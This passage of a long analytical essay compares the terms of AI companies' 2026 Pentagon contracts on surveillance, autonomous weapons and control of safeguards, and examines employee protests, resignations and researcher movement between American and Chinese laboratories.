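The published evidence on contract terms is uneven. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses of its February deal and the additions it announced on 2 March. The wording of Google's deal comes from a report by The Information, which other outlets repeated. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through its own source that the agreement permits "all lawful use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*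 gives only a general standard, "lawful operational use", for the eight companies in the 1 May agreements.

| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Supplier's control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two limits | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | Usage policy only; Anthropic cannot see prompts |
| OpenAI, 27 February | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; otherwise existing law | The model may not direct them "independently" where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
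| OpenAI, 2 March additions | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No change | No change |
| Google, April | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" them without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Google adjusts its safeguards on request and has no veto |
| xAI | Wording not public | Wording not public | Wording not public |
| Eight companies, 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | "Lawful operational use" | Not in the announcement |

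Very little is known about xAI's terms. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes Google's language as similar to the language in the Pentagon's earlier deals with OpenAI and xAI. That description is too vague to establish whether xAI has any limits of its own, especially since OpenAI's and Google's terms differ on who controls the safeguards.

### Surveillance

Anthropic's restriction would have applied even to lawful surveillance, whereas OpenAI's February clause mostly repeated existing law. OpenAI's clause required the military to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence gathering. It also barred the military from using the model for domestic policing, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow.

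The clause also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". An agency could argue that any monitoring under its own rules is constrained. Agencies also treat buying location records from a broker as lawful, so the February text left open the gap Amodei had described the day before OpenAI signed.

The March additions closed much of that gap. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. A second sentence extends the ban to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by using personal information the government has bought. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

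This limit goes beyond existing law as the agencies understand it, because an agency that uses other software can still buy and search the same data. It is broader than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it leaves out the word "mass" and so seems to forbid deliberately tracking a single American. The second sentence records what "the Department understands" the limit to mean, which would make it awkward for the Pentagon's lawyers to argue later that purchased data doesn't count.

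The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would leave more room for interpretation. Suppose an analyst asks the model to examine the movements of every phone near a foreign consulate in Houston to find a spy. The model would process the records of thousands of Americans, but the agency could say that it was deliberately tracking only the spy. The first sentence also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which an agency might read as permission for whatever surveillance those laws allow, although the second sentence makes that reading difficult. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, "US persons" covers citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student or an undocumented immigrant would probably have no protection.

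The Pentagon and OpenAI agreed on these changes after a widespread backlash but had not signed them by 3 March, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September an OpenAI spokesman told the news site The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance. He did not provide the full contract, so outsiders can't check whether the final wording matches the version OpenAI published.

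Google's reported clause is weaker. It names two things the system "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons, and ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers normally write "shall not" to forbid something, while "should not" can mean that both sides hope it won't happen. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

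The sentence is also ambiguous, because the condition about human oversight may apply only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could use Gemini to watch the whole population as long as some of its staff supervised the work. Google's spokesperson used almost the same sentence in public, with the same ambiguity.

### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's clause on weapons is only as strict as the rules outside the contract. It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where existing rules require "human control". If the Pentagon approves a weapon that picks its own targets, as Directive 3000.09 allows, OpenAI's clause does not apply, while Anthropic's restriction would still have applied. OpenAI's third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, likewise covers only decisions for which existing rules already require a human's approval.

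OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) discuss that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and point to the permission for "all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The published text supports OpenAI only in part. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing systems before deployment, but the sentence about human control mentions law and policy without a date.

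The difference became important in June, when the president ordered a rewrite of the directive. If the new version requires less human control, OpenAI can argue that the 2023 rules still bind the Pentagon. The Pentagon can reply that "applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force at the time. One more sentence in the contract, specifying the date of the version that applies for every rule it mentions, would have settled the question.

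OpenAI also relies on delivering its model to the military only through the cloud. It does not install the model on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. The company says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so its system cannot power them. This is a good argument in the case of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data centre could choose targets before the drone takes off, or send it instructions while the connection lasts. OpenAI says this use "cannot happen", but cloud-only delivery just makes some autonomous weapons impractical.

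Google's clause is more specific in that it expressly includes "target selection", but the word "appropriate" weakens it. An officer with one second to approve each of 50 targets is overseeing the system in some sense, but can do little except agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" to prevent this. Five seconds may be too few, but a contract that set a number would at least make it clear when the military had broken it. Hashim (2026), in *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*, reports that some of the May contracts also require human oversight of autonomous missions, but readers cannot judge how much oversight that means without a public text.

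### Who can enforce the limits

When a contract permits every lawful use, the Pentagon's lawyers initially decide what is lawful, and they may do so in secret. The supplier can disagree only if it knows what the military is doing. Anthropic's restrictions avoided part of this problem, because the company could have objected to mass surveillance without proving that it was illegal. But the restrictions did not give the company a way to learn how the military was using its tools. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used them in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

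OpenAI says its agreement with the government for classified work leaves it in control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model, and lets it run and update classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances work with the government, and safety researchers with clearances are also involved. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It therefore claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

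The claim is more reasonable than OpenAI's critics tend to acknowledge. A narrow limit that the supplier can monitor may protect people better than a broad one that the customer can secretly ignore. But a classifier has to recognise a forbidden use from the prompts alone, and a request to match two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters. OpenAI would also have to be willing to end a valuable contract over what the classifier found, even though suppliers who argue can be punished, as Anthropic recently was.

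Some of the contract papers became public in September 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They include a revision of OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, that provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. This confirms part of OpenAI's account, although the engineers' job is to help staff set up and use the system. Engineers in that role may notice misuse, but they also have a reason to keep the customer happy.

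The same document has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It may contain the monitoring rights OpenAI describes, or something much weaker. The papers released on Google and xAI have no such section, but when The Intercept published its report, the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, where an oversight section would most likely appear.

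Google seems to have the least control. Its agreement requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and gives it no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to Reuters. If a Google filter blocked a search of Americans' records, the Pentagon could ask Google to change it. Google could object that the search was unlawful, but the clause about what the system "should not" do would give it little support.

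Citizens can't enforce these agreements because they are not parties to them, and they usually can't read them. As Poulson explains in his newsletter, the government's public spending database does not have to list "other transaction agreements", the form that the Pentagon favours for AI. So the public learns the terms when a company chooses to publish them, an insider leaks them or somebody sues.

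### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in contract revision P00003, the most disputed document in The Intercept's collection. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a revision with that number.

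OpenAI's spokesman said that the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract leaves it out. A Pentagon representative also said that no active contract contains the phrase, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

The evidence does not settle whether the document is the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Officials do sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI would be taking a serious risk by lying about a contract that a court might force the government to produce. But OpenAI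 and the department would both be embarrassed if the clause were real. Publishing the signed version of P00003 would remove most of the doubt.

Either way, the Pentagon evidently wanted the clause before its quarrel with Anthropic became a crisis. The request also has an innocent explanation. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help plan an attack or select targets for a strike, so it is of limited use to an army. A military customer could reasonably ask for fewer such refusals and still accept a ban on mass surveillance. But Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards" on the model.

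If OpenAI's account is true, it privately rejected a term the Pentagon wanted and still kept the contract. That would be a small example of successful restraint. It may have been easier because OpenAI objected to one phrase, while Anthropic objected to the principle the Pentagon cared about most.

The older contracts also make the contrast between Anthropic and its rivals less clear. All four companies agreed in 2025 to brief the Pentagon on future models, forecast their risks and take part in simulated exercises. All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits the companies later defended. The term "autonomous systems" also covers things that are not weapons, such as driverless supply trucks, but Anthropic had offered to do research on making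 autonomous weapons more reliable.

### What the refusal changed

By October the Pentagon had what it had asked for in January. It had several suppliers, the agreements it had announced all used some form of the lawful-use standard, and it had removed from its military work the one company that insisted on stricter limits. The terms also seem to have loosened as more companies signed. OpenAI kept control of its safeguards in February, but in April Google agreed to change its own on request. People who expect rivals to supply what one company refuses would have predicted this.

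Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. If Anthropic had given in instead of publicly refusing, probably few people would have heard about the change and OpenAI would have had little reason to publish its clauses, let alone reopen them within days. The ban on using purchased data addresses the exact problem Amodei had publicised on 26 February, and his refusal very likely helped to put that ban into OpenAI's contract.

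OpenAI might have asked for limits without any of this, since it says it shares both of Anthropic's limits. Its February text is good evidence of how far it would have gone, because OpenAI had chosen that wording, or at least accepted it, before customers began deleting ChatGPT. The February text did not cover purchased data, and the wording improved only after the deletions began.

The terms on weapons did not improve similarly. OpenAI left its weapons clause unchanged in March, and Google's requirement of "appropriate" oversight is close to existing Pentagon policy. Public pressure had focused on surveillance, which ordinary users could imagine happening to them.

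Even the gain on surveillance is seriously limited, because OpenAI's promise covers only its own models. An office that wants to search Americans' purchased location records can turn to Gemini, whose contract has only a "should not", or to Grok, whose terms nobody outside has seen. When several models are available on the same network, the military can do whatever the loosest contract allows by choosing the model it covers. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. If all of them had accepted the March wording, the limit would have been much harder to avoid, but Google's reported terms suggest that this did not happen.

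Anthropic's refusal has had little effect on what the military can do, because rivals supply what it refused, but it has changed the public record. It led one competitor to publish a limit stricter than the agencies' reading of the law, and reporters, customers and members of Congress can now ask the other suppliers why they have not accepted the same limit.

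## Whether researchers hold companies to their promises

Some employees can learn of decisions that their company does not announce. The customers who deleted ChatGPT in February 2026 were reacting to a contract that OpenAI had made public. They could not have reacted to a secret one, or noticed that a developer had skipped a safety test before training its next model. Researchers see test results that their company never publishes, and may know how much computing power its safety teams get. If the company breaks a promise, they can object or leave for a competitor.

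### Why researchers have bargaining power

A long training run uses a lot of expensive computing time, so developers want people who have managed one before. Few people have, because few companies have trained frontier models. When these people move to a rival, they take their experience with them.

Pay gives some idea of what that experience is worth. Ruoming Pang, who had led the team behind Apple's AI models, joined Meta in July 2025 for a package that Business Today reported was worth more than $200 million over several years. The Pentagon's AI contracts that summer were capped at $200 million each. If Meta judged Pang's value correctly, a developer could lose more if two or three such people left than it could earn from one of those contracts. Few researchers earn as much as Pang, but less famous ones can have the same effect if enough of them leave together.

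Researchers can use this power in three ways. Someone with several job offers can choose the most careful company, which raises the gain from refusing (G in the contract inequality). An employee can protest, for example by signing a letter, or resign and explain why, which may also turn customers and reporters against the company. A protest carries an implied threat to resign, so managers have less reason to listen if they expect everyone to stay.

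Employees can check some promises more easily than others. A researcher who works on training will probably know if the company starts on a new model before its safeguards are ready. But few employees, if any, can see what the military asks a model to do on a classified network. They can object to the terms of a military contract, but they will rarely find out if the military breaks those terms.

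### What makes it expensive to leave

Developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. Anyone who resigns early loses the unvested shares. A researcher granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $3 million by resigning after one year, or $9 million if the share price had tripled. A planned stock-market listing is another reason to wait, because shares in a private company are hard to sell.

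In August 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a listing that would value it at $2 trillion and make many of its more than 2,500 employees rich, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026). The company began presenting the shares to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. By 1 December the listing had created hundreds of millionaires, according to Fore's *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (2026).

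Shares also give employees a financial interest in their company's contracts. If turning down a customer lowers the share price by 5 per cent, a researcher with $9 million in shares still to vest loses $450,000. After a listing the effect can reverse, because someone who has sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign over a principle. It is too early to tell whether any of Anthropic's new millionaires will do so.

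If an employee resigns, somebody else may do the work anyway, just as another company may take a contract that the first one refuses. One resignation rarely stops a project, and the person who resigns bears the loss alone. An open letter eases this problem because employees can see how many colleagues agree before anyone gives up a job.

### Project Maven

Employees won their best-known victory over a military contract at Google in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to analyse drone footage with AI as part of choosing targets. Google supplied some of the technology, and most of its staff found out only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology".

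Google's leaders refused to give way at first, as Nolan recalled in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

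The employees got most of what they had asked for. But Google completed the existing contract, and Pichai wrote that the company would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Google also gave up little money, because Maven was a small contract for a company with more than $100 billion in yearly revenue.

The protest took Google out of Maven but did not stop the project. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Maven eventually became the platform into which Palantir built Claude.

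The pledge lasted almost seven years, until Google withdrew it in February 2025. During that time Google was wary of defence work in general, so the employees influenced much more than one contract. Amazon and Microsoft were willing to help build weapons, but that made no difference to employees who only wanted to avoid doing so themselves.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, as Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time. The employees asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. They were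 trying to solve a collective action problem among suppliers, since neither company could use the other as an excuse if both refused.

The open letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. On 27 February, before the deadline that afternoon, the letter had over 300 from Google and over 60 from OpenAI, according to Silberling's (2026) *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total above 450. By 10 March it was nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later counted almost a thousand. Most signatories worked at Google, but Google is many times larger than OpenAI, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff cared less.

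On the afternoon of 27 February, Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was taking shape, and he announced it a few hours later (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He assured them that the government was willing to put OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into the contract. He also said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make the model do it.

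Altman evidently knew what worried his employees, and he offered them a contract with limits instead of the refusal they had asked for. On 2 March OpenAI announced its stronger wording on surveillance. The Information reported that Altman and two colleagues also tried to calm employees by explaining the company's position. Customers were deleting ChatGPT in the same few days, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much its staff influenced the change. They probably had some influence, since a company that has just upset its customers will be anxious not to lose its researchers as well.

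More than 100 AI employees at Google also wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. On 9 March, he and about 30 other employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI supported Anthropic in an amicus brief, which gives a court outsiders' views on a case. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness.

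The signatories acted in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit Google or OpenAI to anything. It asked a court to restrain the government and did not ask the signatories' employers to turn down any business. The following month, Google signed its agreement for classified work. Judge Lin later ruled for Anthropic on other grounds.

HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes similar letters from workers at Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies joined the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks on 1 May.

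### A second appeal at Google

On 27 April, while Google was still negotiating the deal, more than 600 of its employees sent Pichai a letter opposing it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wanted Google to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, a broader demand than Anthropic's two limits. They argued that Google cannot monitor what happens on a classified network cut off from the internet. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explained that the company would have to trust the military to respect any limits.

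Google signed that same week. Management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and planned to continue. By 4 May the letter had about a thousand signatures, but an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had never heard of the deal. The researcher said Google had not clearly told staff that it was negotiating the contract or that it had signed it.

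More than 3 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company signed the 2018 letter. About half of one per cent of a workforce more than twice as large signed the 2026 letter. However, most of the 2026 signatories worked with Google's AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026), and they included senior DeepMind researchers and more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google would find these people hard to replace, so the smaller number alone doesn't explain why management ignored them.

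Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had made protest harder. After 2018 it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees had fewer ways to find others who agreed with them. She also said that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' position. The DeepMind researcher thought automation was having a similar effect, because companies were cutting staff.

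Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could let a contract expire and lose little else. By April 2026 its leaders had seen the government try to shut Anthropic out of the whole defence industry, and they could argue that refusing the lawful-use language carried serious legal and business risks. They could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted it. In the contract inequality, both P, the customer's penalty, and q, the chance of replacement, were much higher than during the Maven protest.

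OpenAI faced the same pressure from the Pentagon but did improve its contract. The main difference was probably public attention. Customers were leaving OpenAI over the same issue its employees had raised, while Google's deal attracted much less notice. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks, told Fortune he was disappointed that Google's deal had not led to a comparable debate, since its terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. Employees seem to have the most influence when customers are angry about the same thing.

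### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware work in OpenAI's robotics division since November 2024, resigned on 7 March over the Pentagon deal. She gave her reasons in posts quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), writing that AI "has an important role in national security", but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

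In a later post, she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026), which reproduces the post. She objected to OpenAI announcing the deal before it had properly defined the limits. She did not object to all military work, and she said she had "deep respect" for Altman. Altman had admitted that the deal was rushed, so they disagreed mainly about how serious a fault that was.

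OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said it had no plans to replace her, according to TechBriefly (2026). In another statement on 9 March, it said she was not a researcher and had not led all of robotics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

The company had an obvious interest in making her departure look minor, but the correction is relevant because she was an experienced hardware manager, and OpenAI lost no one who trained its models when she left. She also resigned five days after OpenAI announced its stronger wording on surveillance, so her resignation can't have caused that change.

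In August Kalinowski joined Anthropic's technical staff to do research, according to Daily News' *Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*. The report does not say why she chose Anthropic, and she had resigned from OpenAI five months earlier, so the move may not have been a response to OpenAI's Pentagon deal and Anthropic's refusal of one. When she resigned, she said she wanted to keep building "responsible physical AI". Anthropic's limits may have attracted her, but so may the chance to start a new hardware project, or shares in a company about to go public.

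### What the recruitment figures show

If restraint attracts researchers, a careful company should be able to hire them without outbidding its competitors. In 2025 Meta instead used very high pay to staff its new Superintelligence Labs. The Chinese technology journalist 钟 (2026) reports in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that Meta hired eight researchers from OpenAI in two weeks. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the hiring to a burglary. Press reports put the largest packages at up to $300 million over four years, though Meta's chief technology officer and some recruits denied stories of $100 million signing bonuses.

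Pang left Meta after only seven months, when OpenAI hired him after pursuing him for months. He could have received only a small part of his multi-year package by then, unless Meta had paid much of it at the start. His case shows that even an enormous offer may not keep someone whom a rival wants badly enough, but one departure is not enough to estimate what share of Meta's recruits stayed. It is also not evidence of ethics as a motive, since neither company is known for refusing military work.

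SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses career data, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. 钟 attributes this frequently quoted ratio to a SignalFire report of February 2026, but SignalFire had already published it in May 2025. It probably describes moves made well before the Pentagon dispute, so it can't be used as evidence that Anthropic's refusal attracted researchers from OpenAI.

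It is also unclear how far the ratio corrects for the size and growth of the two companies. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, three people would move to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. A young, fast-growing company also has more vacancies to fill. Even a perfectly measured ratio would not show why people moved, because career histories list only employers and dates.

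Two departures from Google in June 2026 show how easy it is to read too much into a researcher's move. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic after almost nine years. Around the same time, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, left for OpenAI. Neither man is known to have given Google's classified contract, signed less than two months earlier, as his reason for leaving. Jumper's move alone might look like a protest against the contract, but Shazeer went to a company that has its own contract with the Pentagon.

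The companies' business prospects explain Jumper's move at least as well. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* noted that Google had fallen behind in AI coding tools, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public that autumn. Two of Jumper's colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also moved to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Researchers often want to keep working with people they know, so one departure can lead to several others, whatever the first person's reason was.

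### How few moves can be put down to ethics

The clearest case of a researcher leaving over a broken promise came in May 2024, before the Pentagon dispute, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. He jointly led a team working on the control of future, much more capable AI, and in 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had at the time. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. His resignation made the problem public but did not get the team the computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

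In that case the complaint about ethics was also a complaint about computing power, because safety researchers can't do their work without enough chips. For most researchers the two concerns are separate. Someone may choose a laboratory because it has more chips and have no opinion on its military contracts.

The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, another senior safety researcher at OpenAI, later joined Leike's team at Anthropic, but it does not say that she left in protest. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026 after running his own education start-up. He said that he was excited to "get back to R&D", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026). That reason could apply to any leading laboratory, whether or not it was careful.

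Some researchers also joined OpenAI. It hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, according to Drew's *Thinking Machines’ Personnel Shake-Up*. Lilian Weng, another of the start-up's founders, left in late July because of exhaustion and was reported to have joined OpenAI two days later. A person's reason for leaving one company may have little to do with why they chose the next.

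Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists nine senior people, besides the ethics director whose exit prompted the article, who left OpenAI or reduced their role there that year. Two did so for health reasons. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety and on the company's mission, said that he could pursue safety from outside a frontier laboratory and had been thinking about leaving for some time. The article gives no ethical reason for most of the others.

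Among these well-known departures from AI laboratories, only Leike's and Kalinowski's came with a clear public objection to what the company had done. The number of people who left for ethical reasons is probably higher, because those who resign quietly keep their friends and future references, and someone with unvested shares may wait for more to vest before leaving. Some departures may also be wrongly counted as ethical, since a researcher who moves for money has good reason to mention the new employer's values.

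In February 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that everyone at the company trusted that their colleagues were there "for the right reason". By August he was worried that newer recruits were coming for the money, according to a single unnamed source quoted by Axios. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* reported critics' reply that the company paid the highest salaries in the industry.

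Anthropic tries to limit the role of money. Amodei has refused to raise pay to match rivals' offers because, he says, it would be unfair to other staff and damage the company's culture. The company also interviews every candidate about values and asks about putting the mission ahead of the share price. But candidates can prepare for such questions. 新智元 repeats an unconfirmed story about an applicant who deleted his posts supporting open-source AI, practised calling it a security risk, and got a job paying $1 million a year.

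If Amodei's worry is justified, Anthropic's staff may become a weaker check on its management even as the company attracts more talent. Employees who joined for the shares may gain from the extra revenue if the company drops its limits, whereas those who joined because of the limits would have a reason to leave.

Amodei still asks new recruits to explain their decision to the companies they turned down, and in December he said a rival "gets really sick of it" after hearing such an explanation five times. Those conversations could be much better evidence than career data about whether restraint attracts researchers. But they are private, and Amodei has an interest in which reasons the recruits give.

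## How far American and Chinese laboratories compete for the same people

Most of the well-known researchers who changed jobs in 2026 moved from one American company to another. A few went to China, and several American think tanks warn that more will follow. If safety promises or limits on military work were driving researchers to Chinese companies, American developers would have one more reason to abandon those promises and limits.

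### Two studies of Chinese researchers

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with an earlier sample of 675 authors with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They traced the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were at American companies or universities that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

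Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed, and this group stayed at a similar rate. That is surprising, because in the years before 2025 they had lived through visa delays, a pandemic, and prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often failed.

With only a hundred people in the study, the true share who stayed could be from about 79 to 92 per cent, even if they were a random sample. Only 41 of the 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors, so the study is only a rough guide to the staff of frontier developers. The numbers also don't measure how important some of the leavers were. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who went home after his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

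In June 2026 the Hoover Institution and Stanford published *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, in which Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart concluded that American institutions "train researchers who leave".

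The two results are compatible because the studies started with different groups of people. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers settle in the United States, and later 870 stay, 100 go home and 30 go to other countries. A study that followed all 1,000 would find that 87 per cent stayed, while one that started with the staff of Chinese companies would include only the 100 of them who went home.

Almost everyone who writes a DeepSeek paper has worked for DeepSeek, which is in China, so the 70.3 per cent figure can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to leave. It does show that DeepSeek benefited from foreign training, though less than the figure suggests. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had never had one outside China, and only 80 had ever had one in the United States.

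Many of those American stays were also short. The first version of the study, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), found 49 DeepSeek authors with American experience, 31 of whom had spent just one year in the United States. A one-year visitor is a different case from an engineer who has worked at Google for ten years. However, the 2026 update found that most of the 13 authors who had spent at least five years in the United States had also returned to China.

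The career data probably also include other people's jobs for some DeepSeek authors. Zegart and Johnston took the data from OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research, which lists a children's hospital in Boston, a cancer centre in Houston and a fuel-cell manufacturer among the authors' American institutions. An AI researcher could have worked at any of these, but catalogues often mix up people who share a name, and many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet.

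### Where researchers work now

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the most recent figures in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They examined 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40 per cent of the total, and found that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27 per cent in China and 46 per cent in the United States.

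Roughly half of the increase in the share of researchers working in China came from China educating more of the field, and the rest came from a larger share of its graduates working at home, many of whom had never left. People with a first degree from China made up 57 per cent of the sample, 11 percentage points more than in 2022, and 69 per cent of them worked in China, up from 57 per cent. If that proportion had stayed at 57 per cent, the share of all the researchers working in China would still have risen to about 34 per cent. The data therefore support a weaker conclusion than The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), which took the increase to mean that Silicon Valley's pull on Chinese researchers "is fading fast".

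The United States still gains far more researchers from abroad than it loses. Ma and Yang put its net gain at 2,145 people and China's net loss at 1,729. For every American-educated researcher in China there were 30 Chinese-educated ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Part of that gap exists because the sample had more than four times as many Chinese graduates as American ones.

Hardly anyone in AI who was educated outside China works there. *The two-horse AI talent race*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that of about 4,100 people in a sample who worked in China, 97 per cent had also taken their first degree there. Of about 3,500 who worked in the United States, only 34 per cent were educated in America. The two countries' laboratories therefore compete mainly for people who studied in China, and an engineer from Ohio or Paris who is unhappy at an American developer will almost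 certainly look for another job outside China.

These figures are limited too, because Ma and Yang could include only authors whose public profiles listed their education and employer. Conference papers are also a poor guide to frontier developers, which keep much of their best work secret.

### Who has gone back, and why

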